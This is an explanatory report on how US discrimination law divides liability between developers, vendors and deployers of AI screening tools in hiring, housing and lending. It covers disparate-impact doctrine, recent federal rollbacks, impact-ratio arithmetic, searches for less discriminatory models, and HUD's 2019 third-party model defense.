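# Who is liable when an AI system discriminates: dividing responsibility between developers and deployers

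## What discrimination law requires and who supplies a screening system

Discrimination law in the United States limits how employers, landlords and lenders may choose among applicants. Many of these businesses now leave part of that choice to software, which they often buy from another company. If the software rejects women, older people or members of one racial group more often than others, someone may owe the rejected applicants compensation, but it is often unclear who. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes in the 1960s and 1970s with employers and landlords in mind, not the makers of their tools. Courts, federal agencies and state legislatures are still working out how to divide responsibility between the company that uses a screening system and the companies that built and sold it.

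Derek Mobley's job search illustrates how more than one party can be involved in a rejection. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used an applicant-screening platform from the software company Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts his complaint, which alleged that every application failed, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file.

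In each of those rejections, the employer is the deployer, meaning the company that uses the product to make decisions about people. A deployer could also be a landlord, lender or insurer. The employer wrote the job posting and chose the product, and it is the only company the applicant knowingly dealt with. Workday is the vendor, the company that sells or runs the screening product. The product usually contains a trained model that turns an application into a score or a ranking, and the company that trained it is the model developer. Vendor and developer may be the same firm. But a vendor can also build its product on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trained for many uses, and that developer may not know its model is ranking job applicants. There may also be a human reviewer, typically a recruiter on the deployer's staff who works through the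 list the software produces. A recruiter who reads only the top of that list won't see mistakes further down and so can't correct them.

### Intent and effect

A rejected applicant can bring two kinds of claim. The first, disparate treatment, is intentional discrimination because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin; other statutes add age and disability. An employer that set its software to mark down women would commit disparate treatment, and its use of software would not change the analysis.

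Disparate impact is unjustified harm that a neutral practice causes to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) gives two examples: fitness requirements that women or people with disabilities find harder to meet, and a rule that new hires be recent college graduates, which shuts out many older applicants. Most complaints about screening software are of this kind. A model trained on a company's past hires may favor an unbroken work history and so pass over more women than men, even though no one wanted that result. A plaintiff would struggle to prove intent in such a case. In Mobley's case, the judge dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims and let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

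The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a standardized intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII covers the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

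Congress put the theory into the text of Title VII in 1991, and a case that reaches summary judgment or trial now moves through three steps. A clear recent account of them comes from a document hostile to the doctrine, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). (The office is the unit of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the rest of the executive branch.)

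1. The plaintiff shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact. Unequal numbers in the workforce are not enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaska salmon cannery with mostly nonwhite cannery workers and mostly white staff elsewhere, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to isolate the practice responsible. With screening software, that means tying the gap to the software and not to who happened to apply or to the interviews that came later. Title VII relaxes the demand where the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, which could matter for a model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score.
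2. The employer then has to justify the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff at this point, and Congress moved it to the employer in 1991. Title VII does not define either phrase. Since 1978 the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together, have asked for a validation study: for instance, data showing that people who score higher on a test go on to do the work better.
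3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, meaning another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity. For a screening model this might be a different cutoff score, a version without one of the inputs, or another vendor's product.

Housing law works similarly. Calkins and Walz, in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, trace the housing doctrine to *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also covers neutral policies with discriminatory effects. The Court relied partly on the similarity between the Act's wording and that of the employment statutes.

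The usual measure of disparity is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software passes 120 of the men and 54 of the women on to an interview. The selection rate is 120/400, or 30%, for men and 54/300, or 18%, for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. To reach 0.8, the software would have had to pass 72 women, 18 more than it did.

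A low ratio does not by itself establish liability. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and the software had passed five men and three women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but passing two more women would have raised it to 1. With numbers that small, chance is a good explanation. Even if the gap is large and statistically significant, an employer can win by justifying the practice.

### Whom the statutes name

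All three steps matter only if the plaintiff has sued the right defendant. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs. Its definition of "employer" includes "any agent" of an employer, and Chang points to parallel wording in the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Title VII does not define "agent". The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors. The Fair Housing Act mostly lists prohibited acts, such as refusing to rent, so its usual defendants are housing providers. None of these statutes mentions companies that make or sell screening software.

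A vendor or model developer is therefore liable only if a court can fit it into one of the existing categories. A plaintiff might argue that the vendor acted as the employer's agent, that it is in substance an employment agency, or that it took part in refusing someone an apartment. Mobley, who sued Workday and none of the employers, is testing the agent argument. If such arguments fail, only the deployer is liable, even if it could not see how the product produced its scores. If they succeed, the deployer and vendor may both be liable, which raises the question of how they split the cost.

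This gap existed before AI. The intelligence test in *Griggs* was the Wonderlic, an off-the-shelf product, and the plaintiffs sued only Duke Power. At that time, the publisher supplied the test booklet, while the employer gave the test, chose the passing score and turned people away. Today a vendor may do much of the employer's part as well, for thousands of employers at once. It seems reasonable to ask whether the law's list of possible defendants, written for the older arrangement, still fits.

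### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies used to bring disparate-impact cases and publish guidance on how to avoid them, but since January 2025 they have been withdrawing from both. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took down its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring on January 27, 2025. According to Chang, the EEOC had explained in that guidance that the ordinary disparate-impact analysis applies to algorithmic selection tools.

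In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy." The order made it federal policy to end the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026) and told agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that applies to recipients of federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to bring such claims under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so Calkins and Walz expect the change to end disparate-impact liability under that statute altogether.

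Other agencies followed in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded its provisions in June. The Education Department did the same in July, with immediate effect and no public comment period, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. HUD, the federal housing department, has also proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules.

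The EEOC's actions matter most for hiring software. On June 4, 2026, it issued an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. It had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. In July, its Republican majority voted 2-1 to propose ending the workforce demographic reports that the agency has collected from larger employers since 1966. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the agency has used those reports to guide its enforcement priorities and some investigations. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. The final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. Employers would then lose the main federal guidance on how to justify a selection tool.

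The administration's central argument is constitutional, and the Office of Legal Counsel set it out on June 9, 2026. The office argues that an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal numbers will be tempted to even them out by favoring some applicants because of their race, and that the government may not push private companies into discrimination it could not practice itself. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven committed disparate treatment by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam. White candidates had done better on the exam, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The office adds that nearly every job qualification has some disparate impact on some group, and that unless disparate-impact doctrine is narrow, it works as a mandate for racial proportionality.

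The office did not conclude that disparate impact must go. It concluded that the theory is constitutional only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination, and it rewrote each of the three steps to match:

| Step | What Title VII asks for | How the Office of Legal Counsel reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A particular practice causes the disparity | The plaintiff must allege specific facts showing this from the first filing, and prove it later |
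| Justification | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | It is enough that the practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose; aptitude tests and background checks are presumed job related |
| Alternative | The employer refuses a less discriminatory practice | The alternative must be equally effective, with cost counted, and a reasonable dispute about either favors the employer |

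The opinion does not discuss AI, but the change to the justification step would probably help defendants in AI cases a great deal. An employer could defend a screening score by giving a plausible reason to think it useful, without a study showing that the score predicts performance.

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject nearly all of this. In the abstract of their reply, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, that the office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the statute expressly includes the standard. Other critics worry more about discrimination that goes undetected. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, objected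 to the June enforcement plan by pointing to the "inherent biases" that AI hiring tools can contain. Sixty civil rights and education groups responded to the Education Department that discrimination is not always explicit.

The critics seem to have the better case on the text. "Necessity" ordinarily means more than "helpful," and Congress amended Title VII in 1991 specifically to make employers carry the burden of justification. The statute also expressly disclaims any duty to grant preferences to correct a statistical imbalance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it requires proportionality. The courts may not agree with the critics, however. The Supreme Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* that liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it confined a part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances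 that give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel modeled its reading of Title VII on that decision.

The office also maintains that even a race-neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, a deployer that switched models because it measured an impact ratio of 0.6 might face a disparate-treatment claim. Yet the same opinion treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact as a sign of bad intent, so it is hard to see how a cautious employer could avoid both risks.

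### What survives

The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) notes that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. Title VII's disparate-impact provisions remain in force and private plaintiffs can still sue under them, though Crowell & Moring expect defendants to borrow the Justice Department's arguments. Age claims are somewhat more secure because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left them out of its opinion, on the ground that age, unlike race, is not a suspect classification under the Constitution. In housing, Calkins and Walz, writing for landlords, advise that private disparate-impact claims will remain viable unless Congress or the Supreme Court acts, but that HUD and the Justice Department are extremely unlikely to start new ones.

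State law is also untouched. State and local fair housing laws typically recognize disparate impact, and some states have begun to set separate duties for the developers and deployers of AI systems. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment. The National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed the guidance (NFHA, 2026). For now, then, it is mostly private plaintiffs and state officials who decide which company in the supply chain to sue over a disparate impact.

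## Which party can find and reduce a disparity

A gap in selection rates can come from six parts of a screening process: the training data, the prediction target, the input features, the score cutoff, the applicant pool and the person who acts on the score. Usually, no single company controls all six. The table shows who typically controls each one, though this varies by product and contract.

| Source | Who usually controls it | Who can see it |
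|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer; also the deployer, if it supplies examples of its own staff | Developer |
| Prediction target | Developer | Developer; the deployer only if the vendor explains it |
| Input features | Developer | Developer; vendors often treat the details as proprietary |
| Score cutoff | Deployer, often starting from the vendor's default | Deployer; also the vendor, if it runs the product |
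| Applicant pool | Deployer, through its postings and advertising | Deployer for its own openings; a vendor that runs the product, for all its customers |
| Human reviewer | Deployer | Deployer; the vendor only if its product records final decisions |

### What goes into the model

Developers train a model on past cases, and the model picks up whatever patterns they contain. *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact* (Rieke, Koepke and Janardan, 2019) gives the example of facial recognition, which often works better on white faces because developers trained it mostly on pictures of white men.

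In hiring, the deployer sometimes supplies part of the data. The vendor pymetrics, which trained its own models, screened applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. To build a model for a client, it took the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and contrasted them with random profiles from its database. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of those employees as the client's main influence on the model. If most of them came from one group, the model might favor traits more common in that group. The client would then have contributed to the disparity, probably without being able to see that it had.

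The prediction target is the outcome the developer trains the model to predict. Nobody can measure "good employee" directly, so the developer must pick a substitute, such as a manager's rating or whether the employee stays for a year. If managers rate women unfairly, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will be unfair too. Changing the target can help even without new data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) cites models trained on US tax records. These models had less disparate impact when researchers switched from predicting whether a taxpayer had committed fraud to predicting how much money an audit would bring in.

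Input features are the facts about each applicant that the model uses. Leaving out race and sex doesn't solve the problem, because other features can stand in for them, alone or in combination. The digital-rights group EFF illustrated this with penguins. Many birds can't fly, and many live in Antarctica, but a flightless bird in Antarctica is a penguin. Similarly, a model can combine several harmless-looking facts into a close substitute for race.

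Lenders have more practice than most deployers at checking for disparities. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every lender in their sample that was subject to fair lending law had a team for this work. Many lenders sort possible features into green, yellow and red lists, and ban the red ones. Reviewing features one at a time can miss a disparity that comes from a combination of them, but lenders also test the outcomes of their riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans. The interviewees attributed much of this work to regulators who inspect lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint. Companies that only sell credit scores are not subject to these inspections. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also weakened oversight of lenders by removing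 disparate impact from its main fair lending regulation.

### How the cutoff changes the result

Suppose a vendor's product scores applicants from 0 to 100, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that uses it. The employer sends everyone who scores at least 40 to the next stage. At that cutoff, 720 men and 600 women pass, so the impact ratio is 0.60/0.72 = 0.83, just above the common warning line of 0.8. The next year the employer has fewer openings and raises the cutoff to 70. The applicants have the same scores as before, but only 180 men and 100 women pass, so the impact ratio falls to 0.10/0.18 = 0.56.

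The model is the same in both years. Numbers close to these arise if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and the women's average is about a third of a standard deviation lower. When the cutoff is low, most people in both groups pass, and the difference in averages matters little. When the cutoff is high, only people in the upper tail of each curve pass, and the same difference excludes a much larger share of the women who would otherwise have passed.

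The choice of measure also affects whether a developer notices a disparity getting worse. The difference between the two selection rates shrank from 12 percentage points to 8 in the same year that the impact ratio fell below the warning line, so a developer that tracked the difference would report an improvement.

In this example the developer built the scores and the employer chose the cutoff, and the low ratio resulted from the two together. The developer could have reported the ratio at every plausible cutoff, and the employer could have calculated it before raising the cutoff. If neither did, the developer's result of 0.83, though accurate, did not help an employer using a cutoff of 70. Some products only rank applicants, so the cutoff is wherever the recruiter stops reading, which may change from day to day.

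pymetrics recommended everyone who scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 58% of applicants to the average position. But its clients used the scores in different ways. Some split the recommended group into "recommend" and "highly recommend," and others divided applicants into five tiers. A client that interviewed only the top tier was applying a much stricter cutoff than the one at 0.5, and the impact ratio at 0.5 could not tell it what to expect.

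### Applicants the developer has not met

A developer tests a model before release on the data it has, but the impact ratio that matters in court depends on who actually applies. The pymetrics records, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, show how far test results and actual impact ratios can diverge. The company aimed to remove bias from each model in advance, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected had been built to avoid bias. With all positions combined, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8.

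Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately, as federal guidelines require, and counted it as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the positions they could test, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions drew 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. If Black and Asian applicants for those positions had been selected at the same rate as the most-selected group, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more.

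The study does not establish why disparities appeared after the company had tried to prevent them. A likely reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the vendor's test data. The employer affects who applies through its advertising and stated requirements, while the vendor may not learn who applied until the product is in use.

A disparity is harder to detect when few people apply. If only 100 men and 100 women applied in the invented example, and 18 men and 10 women passed the stricter cutoff, the ratio of their pass rates would still be 0.56. But the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that the researchers required. With 1,000 in each group, it would be more than five. So a small employer may be unable to tell a real disparity from chance. Its vendor can pool data from many customers, but as the pymetrics figures show, pooling can hide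 the positions where the disparity is. If many hundreds of positions are tested separately, a few will show a disparity by chance. Before Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 17.6% of positions.

### Whether a human reviewer corrects the score

Many employers keep a person in the process, partly to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do catch them, in an experiment run mainly at the University of Washington. They recruited people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and analyzed the choices of 528 participants. In each round, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to choose three. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was unqualified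 and was included to check that participants were paying attention. All the names were male.

Participants did the first round without help. In the other three they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which was neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in a third. The moderate bias either matched or reversed preferences the researchers had measured in real language models. In the severe rounds the system recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other.

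Because participants had to choose three people, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always picked more candidates from one race than the other. For high-status jobs, the predicted chance that they would pick more white candidates was:

| Recommendations | Chance of picking more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoring white candidates | 75% |
| Severely favoring white candidates | 90% |
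| Moderately favoring non-white candidates | 25% |
| Severely favoring non-white candidates | 9% |

A participant who picks more white candidates has chosen both white candidates and one of the two non-white candidates. If that happens 90% of the time, a white candidate has a 95% chance of selection and a non-white candidate 55%, an impact ratio of about 0.58. Under the moderate bias, the ratio is about 0.71. Without recommendations, the two groups were selected at almost equal rates, so the software introduced a disparity that the reviewers would not have produced alone.

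Participants who rated the recommendations as poor resisted them only partly, and in some conditions their choices still shifted considerably. Experience in hiring made no clear difference. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% toward candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

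The experiment probably differs from real hiring in important ways. Participants had nothing at stake, most were not experienced recruiters, and the résumés were deliberately close in quality, so participants had little besides the recommendation to go on. Earlier studies disagree on whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. Still, given these results, it is hard to assume that a reviewer who sees the score will correct its bias. Many applicants also never reach a reviewer. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read, so employers typically rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

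The deployer decides how much time reviewers have and whether they look at rejected applicants, so it is the natural party to test the review stage. It needs a record of both the model's recommendation and the final decision to tell whether a disparity came from the model or the reviewer.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A plaintiff can win at the third step of a disparate-impact case by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. One often exists for a trained model, because many different models can be about equally accurate, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Two models might each be wrong about 20 applicants in 100, but about different people, so one might pass far fewer women than the other. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) applies this idea to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.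 It builds one model to minimize disparity and another to maximize it. Both had prediction errors comparable to those of COMPAS, and in some cases lower.

To search for a model with less disparity, the developer first sets a minimum accuracy. It then trains many models, varying the input features, the settings of the training procedure, or only the random numbers used in training. It discards the models that are not accurate enough, measures the disparity of the rest on data it kept out of training, and picks the model with the lowest disparity. It then checks that model on a third set of data, because the low disparity on the second set may be due to chance. The search in *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) kept only models within the top 5% of accuracy and still found between 250 and 464, depending on the dataset. Looking for low disparity can also turn up more accurate models, because it makes the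 search more thorough.

Searching for a less discriminatory model reduces disparity much more in some cases than in others. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) simulated searches through up to 100 retrained models on two public datasets. On the first, which covers whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, picking the decision tree (a model built from a series of yes-or-no splits) with the lowest disparity cut the gap in selection rates by 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate model. For random forests, which combine many such trees, the cut was about one point, with a slight gain in usefulness to the firm. On a smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant reduction.

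Their searches also often missed the least discriminatory model. With random forests retrained on resampled data, the model that looked least discriminatory in the evaluation data was also the least discriminatory on new data 37% of the time for the income dataset. For the German dataset, this happened about 1% of the time, no better than picking one of the hundred models at random. A developer that searches in good faith may therefore reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that penalizing firms for this may be unwise, which seems right because the safest course for firms would otherwise be not to search.

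Critics of a duty to search have objected that it could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. Let *c* be the cost of training one more model and *b* the value of reducing disparity by one unit. The developer may stop once

*b* × (expected reduction in disparity from one more model) ≤ *c*.

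A developer can't know how much training another model should be expected to reduce the disparity, but with this method it can use the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each further model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. A developer could show this calculation to a court. However, the calculation covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, and a different target or set of features might still reduce the disparity further.

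Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, even for a firm that knows everything about its applicants, although such a firm could efficiently find a close approximation. This difficulty should matter little in court if an alternative has to be better by a meaningful amount.

### Who is able to search

Searching for a less discriminatory model requires the training data, the outcomes the model is meant to predict, applicants' demographic data, and the ability to retrain and replace the model. A deployer that licenses a finished product has few of these. It cannot train alternative models, but it can compare vendors, adjust the cutoff, ask for a different version or stop using the product.

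Even an outsider invited to examine a model may struggle to reduce a disparity. Upstart, which uses machine learning to underwrite loans, voluntarily let an independent monitor test its model for disparate impact. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's input features, adjusted the training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities whose performance was within the margin of uncertainty of the original's. Upstart declined the approach, replying that the monitor's alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models." The process took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

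Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that the law should require companies that develop and deploy models to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory versions themselves. Developers already train and compare many versions to find the most accurate, so measuring disparity at the same time should add little cost. The argument is persuasive for a lender that builds its own model. It is harder to apply when an employer buys one, because Title VII places the burden of justification on the employer, but only the developer can do the search. The employer would have to ask its vendor to do the search or provide evidence that it had done one.

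The developer also lacks information, since it must choose a model before anyone has used it on real applicants. If two models look identical in testing and the developer releases one, a year of real applications might reveal that the other would have had less disparate impact. A plaintiff who obtains those records can point to the second model, although the developer had no basis for preferring it at the time. Laufer and colleagues would judge the developer's past conduct only on what it could have known then, but they accept that the later data is the better guide to what it should do next.

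They also warn that a plaintiff with enough flexibility can nearly always construct a model that beats the defendant's on existing records by fitting those records closely. Developers guard against this by testing on fresh data, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the available data. Their proposed definition therefore requires a reasonable projection that the alternative will be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory on future applicants. This projection is hard to make because employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have done the job, and lenders don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

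### Rejection by many employers at once

Some harms are visible only when several employers' decisions are compared. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications were repeatedly rejected. He learned that all the firms had used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Each firm had rejected him only once, so none could have seen the pattern in its own records.

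The pymetrics data is the first large-scale evidence of such rejections from a system in real use. The company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other positions, so one poor session could affect many applications. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, it was 4%, which is also more than chance would predict, though that is only about twenty of 522 people.

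For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants were rejected repeatedly about as often as they would have been if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani's team also had pymetrics score 939 real applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, but to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, a person would have had to apply to 25 related positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

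This evidence has an important gap because the researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Some people may have failed repeatedly because they were poorly suited to the jobs they chose. A shared model is also not always worse for applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which one common ranking makes employers worse off but raises applicants' average welfare. A few people could still be shut out even when the average rises.

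Discrimination law prohibits repeated rejection only if the rejections are connected to a protected trait, as Behm's apparently were. The vendor is best placed to notice such a connection because it holds the scores from every employer.

### Missing demographic data

An impact ratio can't be calculated without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and this information is often missing. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. The employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. If the employer refused and had not collected the information itself, neither company could test the results. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, so they expect their figures to understate adverse impact.

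Access to demographic data differs by industry. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report it. Rieke and colleagues write that the Federal Reserve twice considered allowing lenders to collect it voluntarily for other consumer loans. They also note that banks, employers and housing providers infer race when they lack direct answers. Inference makes testing possible, but it introduces errors and requires some identifying information. Bommasani and colleagues had no access to applicants' names and relied only on what applicants had reported.

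## HUD's proposed defense for users of a third party's model

In 2019 HUD proposed a defense for landlords and lenders that use another company's model, which they usually cannot inspect or retrain. Under this third-party model defense, a defendant could defeat a disparate-impact claim by showing that it had used a recognized third party's industry-standard model as intended. The defense never took effect because HUD left it out of the final rule in 2020. A court then blocked that rule, and HUD now proposes to have no disparate-impact rule for housing. Still, the dispute over the defense raised most of the arguments about whether deployers should be liable for models they did not build.

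### The test HUD set out to change

HUD first put a disparate-impact test for housing into a regulation in 2013, with three steps much like those for employment. Suppose a landlord rejects everyone who scores below 600 on a vendor's tenant score, and this excludes a much larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants. An applicant must first prove that the practice causes the disparity. Under the rule as HUD (2019) later summarized it, the landlord must then prove, with evidence that isn't speculative, that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest, such as collecting the rent. The applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

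Who built the score makes no difference under this test. If the vendor refuses to explain its model, or never checked whether low scorers miss more rent payments, the landlord may have no evidence to offer and would probably lose.

Industries that rely on risk scores wanted more protection. In 2016 HUD refused to exempt insurers' practices, saying it could not define an exemption precisely enough to avoid case-by-case disputes over what it covered. By then, opponents of the 2013 rule had a new argument from the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*, a case about how a Texas housing agency allocated tax credits for low-income housing. The Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing but set limits on them. A plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the disparity, a requirement the Court called "robust causality," so that defendants are not held liable for disparities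 they did not create. The policy must also be an "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier to housing. The Court gave an example, which HUD later relied on, in which federal law substantially limited the agency's discretion. The agency's own policy might then not have caused the disparity, and a court should dismiss the case.

Some commenters told HUD that courts were already applying the 2013 rule and the decision together without difficulty. Others wanted a stricter rule, and some asked for a safe harbor for the complicated models that companies increasingly use to assess risk and creditworthiness.

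### Three defenses for models

HUD's proposal, published on August 19, 2019, offered three defenses to a defendant whose model, such as a risk-assessment algorithm, had allegedly caused a disparity.

| Defense | What the defendant would show | How the plaintiff could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The model's material inputs are not substitutes or close proxies for protected traits, and the model predicts credit risk or something similar | The analysis is flawed; for example, an input does correlate with a protected trait |
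| Third-party model | A recognized third party that determines industry standards produces, maintains or distributes the model; the defendant did not determine its inputs and methods and uses it as intended | The defendant's unique use or misuse of the model caused the disparity |
| Neutral review | An unbiased outside reviewer found the model statistically sound and accurate, with no close proxies among its inputs | The reviewer is not neutral, or the review is incomplete |

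Unlike the inputs defense and the neutral-review defense, the third-party model defense required no evidence about the model itself. A landlord would not have had to show that the score predicted anything or that anyone had tested it for disparities. All three were complete defenses, so a plaintiff who identified an equally accurate and less discriminatory model would apparently still have lost. HUD also contemplated that defendants could raise the defenses as early as a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiff had obtained any documents from the defendant.

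HUD presented all three defenses as ways to show that the defendant's use of the model lacked a robust causal link to the disparity. That description fits the third-party model defense poorly, because a landlord who rejects everyone scoring below 600 turns away the same people no matter who built the scoring model.

### What the terms would have covered

HUD did not define "recognized third party" or "industry standards," and did not include them in its examples when it invited comments on whether to define other terms, such as "algorithmic model." Under the regulation's text, the defense depends on whether the third party determines industry standards, but under HUD's explanation it depends on whether use of the model is standard in the industry. An established credit score might meet both tests. A new product from a well-known scoring company might meet only the first, and a start-up's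 tenant score might meet neither, even if it had the smallest disparity of the three.

Wide use is also weak evidence that a model is fair. If a model wrongly marks down one group, wider use leads more landlords to reject the same people. HUD (2020) received 45,758 comments on the proposal, and its summary of them in the final rule includes the objection that an industry-standard algorithm could still have a discriminatory impact. Some commenters warned that the proposal's undefined terms would increase litigation costs, while others wanted "industry standard" left undefined so that its meaning could change with the industry.

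The condition that the defendant not determine the model's inputs or methods could have discouraged landlords from improving a product. Suppose a landlord learned that old eviction filings, including cases tenants had won, were lowering many Black applicants' scores, and asked the vendor to exclude those filings. The landlord would arguably have helped determine the inputs and put its defense at risk, while a landlord that accepted the default settings without question would have been safer.

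Whether a landlord uses a model "as intended" depends on what the vendor says it intends. Most landlords choose their own cutoff, and the earlier hiring example showed that moving a cutoff can turn an acceptable impact ratio into a very low one. If the vendor permits any cutoff, a landlord that raises its cutoff from 600 to 700 is still using the score as intended. But if the vendor instructs customers to check their results by race first, most landlords probably aren't using the score as intended. A vendor would have a commercial reason to describe the permitted uses broadly when selling the score and narrowly when someone sues over it.

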